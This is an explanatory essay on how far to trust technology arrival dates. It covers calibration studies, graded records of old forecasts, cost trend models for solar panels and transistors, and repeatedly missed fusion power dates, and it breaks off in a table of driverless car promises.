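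Each technology also arrives only once, and Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people doubt anyone can give a probability to a unique event. A researcher can still measure a person's calibration across claims about different events, but most people who name a date have made too few claims for that. A listener therefore has to rely on how often other people's forecasts on other questions came true.

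All this suggests that technology dates are probably at least as overconfident as the ranges in these experiments, but that is an inference from other kinds of forecast, and few studies have tested technology dates directly. In 2020, specialists questioned by Gruetzemacher and colleagues put checking how earlier forecasts had turned out among the top priorities for research on AI forecasting.

Quizzes could also mislead about dates, because researchers choose the quiz questions, while advocates choose their own technology and tend to be people who think it will come soon. The advocates' dates may therefore be too early as well as too precise. The finance executives' errors don't show this bias, since they fell about equally on both sides.

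Breaking the forecast into stages doesn't solve the problem either. Lichtenstein and colleagues discuss a large American nuclear safety study from the 1970s that built its estimates from 90% ranges for component failure rates. They warn that if the ranges were too narrow at every level, the errors would not cancel out. Likewise, if a timeline has five independent stages and the range for each is half as wide as it should be, so is the range for the total.

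Baruch Fischhoff's *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts Tetlock's experts, whose confidence people should discount, with Murphy and Winkler's forecasters, "who know how much they know". Fischhoff argues that people can tell which kind a given group of experts resembles only if the experts state their confidence explicitly and someone compares it with what happens. Advocates who publish a probability deserve some credit for making that comparison possible, even if the probability turns out to be too high.

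### Widening an advocate's range

A listener who doesn't know an advocate's record can still adjust the advocate's range. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) proposes taking the range a person would naturally give and widening it by a factor based on how often such ranges turn out to be right.

Suppose that in 2026 an advocate is 90% sure that a machine will arrive between 2030 and 2042, with a 5% chance that it comes earlier and a 5% chance that it comes later. McKenzie and colleagues put the hit rate of 90% ranges at about 50%. On a bell curve, a range with a 50% chance of containing the truth extends 0.674 standard deviations either side of the centre, and a range with a 90% chance extends 1.645. To have a 90% chance of containing the truth, the advocate's range should therefore be about 2.44 times as wide (1.645 ÷ 0.674).

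Applying this directly to the years gives 2021 to 2051, which is no use because 2021 has passed. For quantities that can't be negative, the 2025 proposal recommends working with ratios. The advocate's range runs from 4 to 16 years ahead. Its centre is 8 years, since 8 is twice 4 and half of 16. Raising this ratio of 2 to the power 2.44 widens it to about 5.4. The new range runs from 8 ÷ 5.4 to 8 × 5.4 years ahead, or about 2027 to 2069.

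The median is still 2034, but the chance that the machine has not arrived by 2042 rises from 5% to 25%. A government that planned to have a replacement industry ready by then should take the risk of delay seriously. The result depends heavily on whose hit rate the listener uses. This table assumes the same factor applies to 80% and 90% ranges.

| Borrowed hit rate | Widened 90% range |
|---|---|
| Experts with the four-step method (68% for 80% ranges) | 2029 to 2046 |
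| People in typical experiments (50% for 90% ranges) | 2027 to 2069 |
| Finance executives (36% for 80% ranges) | 2027 to 2079 |

The calculation also assumes that errors follow a bell curve on the ratio scale, but Bailey found that very large errors by scientists are far too common for that. Under a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is close to the curves he fitted, the same 50% hit rate would stretch the advocate's range to about 2121. The measured hit rate is good evidence that the range is too narrow, but it gives little indication of how late the machine might be in the worst case.

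A listener can also widen a range too much, because an advocate who knows about this research may already have widened it. The 2025 proposal tests the method on the career passing yardage of the American football player Tom Brady, where the original guess of 20,000 to 100,000 yards already contained the answer of 89,214. Jon Baron, who commented on the proposal, doubted that any mathematical correction would work consistently, because he saw the problem as psychological.

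The most important assumption is that the advocate's central date is right on average. Widening the range around 2034 also raises the chance of arrival before 2030 from 5% to 25%, which makes sense only if advocates' dates are as likely to be too late as too early. If their dates are usually too early, the listener should also move the central date later, by an amount that can be estimated only from the record of past technology forecasts.

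## How long-range technology forecasts have turned out

To correct an advocate's date, a listener needs to know how early or late such dates have usually been. Researchers have graded several collections of old technology forecasts and found success rates from 14% to 89%. Much of the difference arises because some researchers asked whether the technology existed by the deadline, while others asked whether it arrived close to the stated year.

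### Whether the technology existed by the deadline

In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) through 3 ("not yet") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower.

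In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts passed. The highest-rated forecasts were for cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. Forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defence rated lowest.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. This could mean that they expected at least ninety of the hundred to arrive, or only that they thought at least ninety had a good chance. Muehlhauser favours the first reading because they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and gave them even odds "give or take a factor of five", or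 roughly 17% to 83%. Each innovation on the main list should therefore have had a probability above 83%.

If Kahn and Wiener gave every item on their main list a 90% probability, their Brier score was 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50%. Even at 65%, the lowest probability Muehlhauser thinks "a great likelihood" could mean, they would have scored 0.29. It is hard to read a list of "very likely" innovations as anything other than predictions, although Kahn and Wiener denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

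Forecasters of military technology seem to have done far better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts. They counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally. They could also give partial credit. For example, a forecast that combat aircraft would use tilting rotors received about half credit.

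The average mark was 0.76. Kott and Perconti found that 66 of the forecasts (81%) earned at least half marks, but the success rate falls to 73% if a forecast needs more than half marks to pass. They also found that 72 (89%) pointed to a line of research that had made significant progress and was still active. That figure is almost no evidence about whether the dates were right, since researchers can work on a technology for a century without finishing it.

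Kott and Perconti compare their result with a study by Parente and Anderson-Parente, who in 2011 checked 18 scenarios about mental health care written in 1981. The forecasters had expected nine to happen and nine not to, and they were right about 13, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty, but chance is a weak baseline. Someone who predicted that none of the 18 would happen could have got as few as four right or as many as 14, depending on which five forecasts were wrong.

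### Whether it arrived near the stated year

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, applied a harder test to forecasts that named a year, allowing an error of 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. A technology predicted in 1990 to arrive in 2000, for example, had to arrive between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that about 38% of forecasts made up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of those made further ahead did. The long-range forecasts did worse even though the 30% allowance gave them a wider margin in years.

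A well-calibrated forecaster could score 14% on this test. In 2026, the specialist in the first section's example gave a median of 2050, 24 years ahead. The rule would count that forecast as correct if the technology arrived between about 2043 and 2057. If the specialist's probability is spread evenly between the stated dates, only about 11% of it falls in that window, so the specialist should expect to fail the test about nine times in ten. A low score shows that the dates were unreliable, but it shows overconfidence only if the forecasters claimed more precision than they achieved.

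Mullins, one of the researchers, later ran a larger study for Open Philanthropy, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). She collected 769 forecasts from 16 reports, all looking at least ten years ahead and covering population, energy, the environment and the economy as well as technology. She could check 435 and used 423 in the statistical analysis, with the same 30% rule. The forecasts did better than uninformed guesses, and those that looked more than twenty years ahead were no less accurate than those that looked ten. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier study. Accuracy may fall mostly within the first decade or so and then level off, and Mullins's sample contained few subjects that change as unpredictably as new technologies.

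Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to give a date that was too late as one that was too early, and Mullins found the same. On this evidence, a listener should widen the range around an advocate's date but leave its centre alone. That advice is weaker for advocates because the forecasts in Mullins's study came from governments, industry bodies and research firms, not from people promoting one invention. Her measure of lateness also requires the year the event happened, so it excludes forecasts of technologies that still haven't arrived, which are the worst misses. Kahn and Wiener's list, where more than half the items failed to appear on time, looks much more like an advocate's record.

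### Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil has the best-documented record of the advocates. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. He combined the first two groups and reported a success rate of 86%.

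Other people have rated his predictions lower. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, asked volunteers to judge the predictions for 2009, and their verdicts split about evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong thought this was a good result for forecasts made ten years ahead, and he was probably right, since many of the predictions described large changes in how people use computers. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019, and the 34 volunteers rated more than half of them plainly false.

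A forecaster and an outsider can grade the same prediction differently, as happened with one of Kurzweil's. He had expected a supercomputer to reach 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for the human brain, by about 2009. The fastest machine on the standard list then ran at less than a tenth of that speed. Kurzweil replied that he counted Google's many computers together as one supercomputer. No machine passed that speed in the standard test until 2013, about four years late. Still, the trend he was following was real, and anyone who had planned for such a machine in the early 2010s would have been well served.

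Kurzweil's record therefore supports moving his dates later, at least for forecasts twenty years ahead. It doesn't show how much later, because Armstrong's volunteers judged whether each statement was true in 2019, not when it became true.

### Why the scores differ

| Graders | Forecasts | Years ahead | Test | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | Experts' average rating was 2 or lower | about 45% |
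| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 on mental health care | 30 | Happened or not, as forecast | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on land warfare | 20–29 | At least half marks | 81% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology forecasts | up to 10 | Within 30% of the horizon | about 38% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology forecasts | 11 or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Kurzweil | 147 of his own | 10 | His own judgement | 86% |
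| Armstrong's volunteers | Kurzweil's for 2009 | 10 | Volunteers' judgement | about half |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 of Kurzweil's for 2019 | 20 | Volunteers' judgement | less than half |

The same forecast can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose someone predicted in 1967 that a machine would exist by 2000. If it appeared in 1985, the forecast would pass Albright's test but fail the 30% rule, which allows about ten years either way. If it appeared in 2006, the reverse would be true. In a real case, forecasters in 1972 expected carbon dioxide in the air to reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The concentration was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005, so the forecast missed its deadline but passed the 30% rule, and its error in the quantity itself was less than 3%.

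A rule designed for dates also produces strange results when graders apply it to other kinds of forecast. Open Philanthropy found several such results when it checked the grades in the study it had commissioned from Mullins. In 1975, forecasters said that three ground stations would have certain antennas in 1985. They did, but the graders marked the forecast wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already there in 1972. Another forecast, that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, has no arrival date. Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

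Vague wording gives graders still more freedom. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The grade depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Kott and Perconti left such forecasts out, so they graded only the forecasters' clearest statements. They also removed the conditions from forecasts, turning "possible, if research goes well" into "will be available", which overstated the forecasters' confidence.

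Some of the difference is real, because some technologies are easier to forecast than others. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that people in 1967 could already see computers getting steadily better and cheaper. Kott and Perconti's scientists scored forecasts about gathering and handling information 0.87 on average, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't tell why from their data.

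### What old forecasts cannot settle

Muehlhauser reviewed this research in 2019 because Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more when making grants. He concluded that he could learn little from the record. He found that old forecasts were vaguely worded and rarely came with probabilities, so researchers can't check how well calibrated the forecasters were.

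Hardly any study compared the forecasts with a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple extension of past figures. Without one, nobody can tell whether a success rate of 76% reflects skill or easy questions, such as whether the world's population will stay above five billion. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since even the sponsors of the most famous exercises apparently never went back to check the forecasts.

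Tetlock's study of political experts avoids most of these faults, and the experts' calibration hardly worsened over the horizons he reported in 2005. Scores reported by Open Philanthropy imply a typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency of about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead and 16 points for those mostly three to five years ahead. This is somewhat encouraging for long-range forecasting, but five years is a short time for a new technology, and the questions were about elections, budgets and borders.

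The studies also provide very little evidence about sceptics' accuracy, because they mostly graded claims that something would happen. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they didn't count technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them.

Mullins found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, which might help a listener judge a forecast. But people use trends where a trend exists, and those subjects may be easier to forecast. A fair comparison needs both methods to forecast the same thing.

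### Forecasting a cost from past costs

Statistical forecasts are easier to test, because a researcher can make a forecast using only the data that was available in any past year and check it immediately. Farmer and Lafond did this in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) for the cost of a unit of technology, such as a watt of solar panels or a single transistor.

They work with the logarithm of the cost, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, μ, plus a random shock whose typical size (standard deviation) is K:

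log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

A μ of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift, and the shocks in it are permanent. If a shortage makes panels 20% more expensive than expected this year, the model's forecast for every later year also rises by 20%. Someone who fits a straight line through the data instead assumes that costs will return to the line, which makes the distant future look more certain than it is.

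To forecast the cost τ years ahead, they take the latest figure and add τ times the average yearly change so far. This can go wrong because new shocks accumulate and because the past average was not the true drift. The shocks partly cancel, so their contribution to the squared error grows in proportion to τ. A mistake about the drift repeats every year in the same direction, so its contribution grows with τ², although more past data makes it smaller. With m past yearly changes to learn from, the average squared error, measured in units of K², is:

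(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The fraction at the front accounts for estimating K from the same data and is close to 1 when the record is long. The square root of the whole expression gives the typical error as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 past changes | Typical error with 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 K | 1.0 K |
| 5 | 4.5 K | 2.5 K |
| 10 | 7.7 K | 3.7 K |
| 20 | 14.1 K | 5.9 K |

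Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each possible starting year, they used the previous six years of costs to forecast up to twenty years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

The likely reason is that good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a number, θ, for how strongly one year's shock carries over into the next. A value of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly every horizon, but they chose it to fit those same errors. A separate estimate from the technologies' own histories gave 0.25, which fitted less well. There were also signs that costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years.

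The test makes trends look more reliable than they would have seemed at the time, because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at their whole history, including years that a past forecaster could not have seen. One of the 13 they dropped was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. An enthusiast in the 1950s could not have known to exclude it. Most of the 53 are also chemicals and metals, which are very different from an invention that nobody has made yet.

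### An example with solar panels

In 2013 solar panels cost $0.82 per watt. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes to work with, which gave a μ of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. To forecast the price in 2030, 17 years later:

1. The logarithm should fall by 17 × 0.10 = 1.7, so the median price is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15.
2. Without runs of good and bad years, the squared error is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58, and its square root is 0.76. Farmer and Lafond leave out the fraction at the front here because the record is long.
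3. Allowing for runs, with θ at 0.63, raises the squared error to 1.07 and its square root to 1.03.
4. A price no lower than in 2013 would be 1.7 ÷ 1.03 = 1.65 standard deviations above the forecast, which has a probability of about 5%.

The model's 80% range for 2030 is about $0.04 to $0.56 a watt. Without step 3, the estimated chance of no improvement would have been 1%. By late 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for about $0.10 a watt, well below the model's median of $0.27 for that year. Adjusted for inflation, the price was below the model's 80% range but within its 95% range.

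The same figures also give a range of dates for reaching a given price, and the range is wide enough that it should worry anyone who gives a narrow one. For a solar panel price that the trend reaches in exactly ten years, the chance that the actual price is that low passes 10% after about four years but takes about 30 years to reach 90%. This 80% range is about 25 years wide, even though the trend is as well documented as almost any in technology.

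Dates for transistors are much easier to forecast. Their cost fell by about 39% a year in Farmer and Lafond's data (a μ of −0.50), with a K of 0.24. The same calculation, with the same θ, gives a range from about seven and a half years to thirteen and a half. The width of the range depends on the size of the shocks compared with the yearly improvement. A bad year for solar panels can undo more than a year of progress, while a typical bad year for transistors only halves that year's progress. This may be why forecasters in Albright's and Kott and Perconti's studies did so much better on computing than on machinery.

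The model gives only a 91% chance that solar panels will be any cheaper in nine years, so an advocate who is 95% sure of a technology that far ahead is making a strong claim.

### Experts against trends

Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, made the fair comparison that Mullins could not. For six energy technologies, they compared actual costs in 2019 with probability ranges that specialists had given in earlier years and with statistical forecasts made from data available in the past. Some of these statistical forecasts extended the cost trend over time, as Farmer and Lafond do. The others used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles.

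The statistical forecasts had ranges that contained the true cost much more often than the specialists' ranges did, and medians that were closer to it. Specialists also tended to give narrower ranges for 2030, which fits what psychologists have found with quiz questions. Other reviews of experts' forecasts of technology cost and performance have also found that the true value fell outside the range too often.

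But both methods were too pessimistic about nearly all six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy industry, as governments subsidised clean power and markets grew. Past trends could not reflect policies that had yet to be adopted. Specialists on the whole failed to foresee the change, though in principle they could have.

Specialists have underestimated how quickly wind power costs would fall. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021), which compares surveys from 2015 and 2020, found that costs had fallen far more in those five years than specialists had expected. The 2020 forecasts of costs in 2050 were about half those in the earlier survey. Gambhir, a researcher interviewed by Quartz, suggested that specialists may be protecting their reputations, because experts "risk getting laughed out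 of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar power costs have fallen that fast.

Specialists are sometimes too optimistic, however. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. The Clean Air Task Force (2023), an environmental group, blames some failed auctions and cancelled offshore wind farms in Britain and the United States on planners who relied too rigidly on a single forecast. It recommends that they also plan for costs that fall slowly or rise. The direction of the error depends on the technology, so specialists' dates aren't necessarily too late.

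Forecasting from trends also requires data, which the most ambitious technologies don't have. For an emerging technology, expert judgement is often the only source available, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. Asking experts about a technology's design may work better than asking them to predict its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which specialists rate how complex a design is and how much engineers must adapt it to each site. Researchers then look up how fast the costs of similar technologies have fallen. In a check against the actual costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the real figures. Those three technologies already existed, so the check is weaker evidence that the method would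 work for a machine whose design is still unknown.

### Choosing the level that counts

Forecasters can use a trend to estimate when a technology will reach a measured level, such as a price of $0.10 a watt. They still have to decide which level would make the technology transformative, and that decision can matter more than the trend. *From Sputnik to Starship* projects that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $1,600 by 2030 and $300 by 2040, if the total weight launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year. An advocate of factories in space who thinks they would be profitable at $300 a kilogram would therefore predict 2040. If the factories actually need a cost of $30, the date moves to about 2054, assuming costs keep falling at the rate projected for 2030 to 2040.

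A mistake about the level of performance required shifts the forecast date more when the technology improves slowly. A tenfold error moves the date by about 23 years for a technology that improves as fast as solar panels did, but by less than five for one that improves as fast as transistors. Because computing hardware improves quickly, Kurzweil's rough estimate of the brain's computing power hardly affected his hardware date.

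The scale itself may be open to dispute. *The structure of technological learning* found that, for machines that make hydrogen from water, the same learning rate led to substantially different costs under different reasonable assumptions about, for example, whether manufacturers of one design learn from those of another.

Chess was unusually well suited to forecasting because players already had a rating system and a world champion to beat. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and correctly extrapolated that one would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. They were forecasting only two years ahead and had a specific rating as their target. In 2020, researchers had no comparable target for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can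 do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. To extrapolate to that milestone, a forecaster has to choose something else to measure and judge how much of it would be enough.

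## What repeated misses show: fusion power and driverless cars

Advocates have promised fusion power so often that its arrival date has become a joke, and driverless cars were getting the same reputation until about 2024. Readers can compare a new date for either technology with its earlier dates, which are better evidence than the average record of all technology forecasts. But missed dates don't automatically discredit the next one. How much they count against an advocate depends on how confident the advocate was.

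### When a receding date makes sense

If a technology has the same chance, p, of arriving each year, the chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is (1 − p)^n. The median arrival time is the n at which this chance falls to 50%. For a median of ten years, p has to be 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7%.

If ten years then pass without it, the chance of waiting at least another n years is:

(1 − p)^(10 + n) ÷ (1 − p)^10 = (1 − p)^n

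This is the formula the forecaster started with, so the median is still ten years away. Radioactive atoms decay this way, and a technology that depends on one unpredictable idea might arrive the same way. A forecaster who said "ten years" in 2000, 2010 and 2020 could have been consistent, as long as "ten years" meant a median.

It is much harder to defend someone who was 90% sure of arrival within ten years and repeated the claim after each miss.

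| Decades without arrival | Probability if 50% was right each time | Probability if 90% was right each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 1 in 10 million |

These figures don't depend on the misses being independent, because the forecaster made each claim knowing that the earlier ones had failed. The claims must cover separate periods, so if an executive promises something "next year" at four events in one spring and it doesn't happen, that counts as one miss.

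Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the advocate's 90% claims come true 90% of the time and that they come true 30% of the time. After one miss, the chance that the advocate is calibrated falls to 12.5%, and after three it falls to 0.3%. The listener should then give the advocate's fourth claim about a 30% chance of coming true, which is far below 90% but still well above zero.

A forecaster who keeps giving even odds should eventually lower them too. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) recalled sixty years of briefings in which the reactor was ten years away when the programmes were ten years old, and twenty years away when they were twenty. He meant this as a joke, but someone who knows only how long people have been trying should predict almost exactly that. If they start by treating every yearly chance of success from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the chance of m more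 years of failure after n years of it is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). This reaches 50% when m is n + 1, so after twenty years of failure the median arrival date is 21 years away.

### Fusion dates since the 1950s

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the Sun. In March 1951, President Perón announced that Argentina had achieved controlled fusion, which was the field's first false start. According to Inference, he cancelled the programme a year later, and the results turned out to be fraudulent.

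The best-known early forecast came from the physicist Homi Bhabha, who chaired a United Nations conference on atomic energy in 1955. *Fusion history beyond the fiascos* quotes him as venturing to predict that "a method will be found" for releasing fusion energy under control within two decades. According to Modern Power Systems, when a reporter at the next conference asked him how long it would now take, he answered "Twenty minus two". Bhabha kept to his original date, so anyone could check his forecast in 1975, and nobody had a working reactor by then.

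A 1960 report forecast about 250 fusion power stations in Europe within twenty years. David Rose was more careful in 1968. According to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*, he thought full-scale development could begin within five years and power might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, or between 1993 and 2003 if development began in 1973.

Later estimates by fusion scientists put the first grid power an average of about 19 years away in the early 1990s, which implied a date of about 2012. The average rose to 28 years in the early 2000s (about 2031), was the same in the early 2010s (about 2041), and fell to 18 years in the early 2020s (again about 2041). The implied date did not change over those last ten years, which is modest evidence that scientists now know more about the remaining work.

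### The American plan of 1976

The strongest defence of the old fusion dates is that governments never funded the programmes they depended on. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*, which set out five possible programmes, each with its own budget and date for a demonstration reactor that would produce electricity. The costs below come from that plan and run from 1978 until the reactor starts.

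| Programme | Demonstration reactor | Total cost in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level of effort research | Perhaps never | – |
| II. Moderately expanding | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive (the reference case) | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The middle three cost nearly the same in total, so Congress could have had the reactor years earlier by spending the money sooner. The reference case needed an average of $740 million a year, or roughly $2.6 billion in 2012 prices.

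The programme got much less. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) puts average American spending at about $1 billion a year from 1975 to 1982 and $300–400 million a year from 2000 to 2012, figures that appear to allow for inflation. In 1990 American planners set a new target of a demonstration reactor in 2020 if the budget rose to about $600 million a year by the mid-1990s. But in 1995 Congress gave fusion 40% less than the Department of Energy had asked for and said to expect no increases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*.

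ERDA's 1998 date depended on funding that the program never received, so it doesn't count as a miss, but nobody knows whether the program would have met it with the funding. ERDA itself thought that a reactor could be ready as early as 1995 or as late as 2005 under the reference budget, depending on how the experiments went. Before the deepest cuts, a large test machine at Princeton had already started late, in December 1982 instead of mid-1981 as ERDA had scheduled.

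Defenders of a missed forecast can also claim afterwards that it required more money. *History of Prime Movers* argues that fusion would probably have arrived by the turn of the century with at least $30 billion a year from 1980, more than ten times what ERDA asked for. ERDA, by contrast, put its own figures in writing beforehand.

### ITER's schedules

ITER is an international fusion experiment under construction in southern France. It is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold the hot fuel. Its main goal is to release 500 megawatts of heat from fuel heated with 50 megawatts. The fuel is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that most planned fusion power stations would also use. The table combines World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project* with ITER's own later announcements.

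| When ITER set the schedule | First operation | Deuterium–tritium operation | Years until deuterium–tritium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 2018 | 2026 | – |
| July 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 | 17 |
| June 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 | 19 |
| July 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | 15 |

The expected wait for ITER, the most important fusion experiment, shrank by only about two years between 2010 and 2024. The constant-chance argument is no excuse for this, because it applies to a discovery that might come at any time. In a construction project, each finished magnet leaves less work to do, so the wait should shrink. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) blames the pandemic, the difficulty of making first-of-a-kind parts, defects that needed repair, and over-optimistic planning.

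ITER also changed what "first operation" means. In 2016 its governing council endorsed December 2025 for the first plasma (the hot gas in which fusion happens) and called the schedule "challenging but technically achievable", according to ITER's *It's now official* (2016). The first plasma would have been a brief, low-power test in an incomplete machine. ITER has since dropped that test, which its director called "rather symbolic", according to Science Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. The machine that starts in 2034 should be far more complete, so the nine-year slip overstates the delay. Full plasma current has slipped only three years, from 2033 to 2036. Still, ITER missed the date for first plasma, which the council had chosen as its public target.

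The project has started well on its newest schedule. In July 2026, workers installed the sixth of the reactor chamber's nine sections almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

### Fusion on the grid, as of late 2026

Private companies now give much earlier dates than ITER's timetable suggests. In 2023 Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, and in 2024 Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced a power station in Virginia for the early 2030s. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) reports that 71% of the 56 companies in the industry's 2026 survey expected the first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. In 2021 over two-thirds of 35 companies had given the same decade. Confidence has barely changed in five years, but the expected date has not slipped, which is better than fusion's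 reputation suggests.

The companies' individual records are poor. *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (Manheimer, 2024), a critique by a fusion physicist, lists some of their missed dates. Helion expected to reach scientific breakeven, where fusion releases as much energy as is used to heat the fuel, by 2017. Tri Alpha promised a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020. In 2014 Lockheed promised a prototype in five years and a commercial product within ten. Manheimer expects all the current companies to fail.

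Fusion companies' dates also depend on money. In an earlier survey, companies said that together they needed another $77 billion to get their first pilot plants running, eight times what investors had committed by then (World Nuclear News, *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*). The industry has since had a record year, which brought the total raised over six years to $14.2 billion (World Nuclear News, *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says*, 2026). But only one company has to succeed for there to be a first plant, and the median company said it needed $700 million.

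Specialists outside the companies are more doubtful. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, said in September 2026 that connecting a fusion plant to the grid "will never happen" within five to ten years. *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026), which reprints the remark from the *Financial Times*, adds that no fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than its own facility uses. Bécoulet's statement rules out 2028 but not 2038, so he and most of the companies could both be right.

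Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, go further and see no future for magnetic machines in civilian power. They favour rival methods, which is a reason to discount their verdict somewhat, but the difficulty they describe is real. A reactor that supplies one gigawatt of electricity would burn about 160 kilograms of tritium a year. Tritium is very rare in nature and half of any stock decays in about 12 years, so the reactor would have to make its own. It would also have to withstand the fast neutrons that fusion gives off.

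Applied to the 71 years of failure since Bhabha's forecast, Turchi's rule gives a 15% chance of success by the end of 2039. This is only a rough comparison, because the rule uses elapsed time alone, ignores everything physicists have learned, and starts from the far too hopeful assumption of a 50% chance in the first year. Recent progress justifies a higher figure. In 2010 the inventor Danny Hillis bet that a fusion milestone would come by the end of 2020. The National Ignition Facility in California reached it in December 2022, when a fusion reaction gave out more energy than the lasers had delivered to it. Long Now's *A Fusion Breakthrough, A Lesson on the Pace of Progress* notes that he missed by two years. On this evidence, success by 2028 looks very unlikely and success by the late 2030s looks possible, but the evidence doesn't justify 90% confidence.

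News reports still confuse the milestones. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap* (2026) describes a European plan for "commercialisation by 2034". Feore explains in *Brussels bets on fusion power* (2026) that 2034 is the deadline for having the regulations, industry and finance in place, and that the plan sets no date for producing electricity.

### What executives promised about driverless cars

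Driverless cars attracted a burst of confident dates over a much shorter period.

| Speaker | Date | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2014 | In five or six years, people will be able to sleep in the car until it arrives |
| Elon Musk | December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" |
| Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016 | Cars with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride services in 2021 |
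| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Driverless cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years |
| General Motors | November 2017 | Large-scale driverless taxi services in big cities in 2019 |
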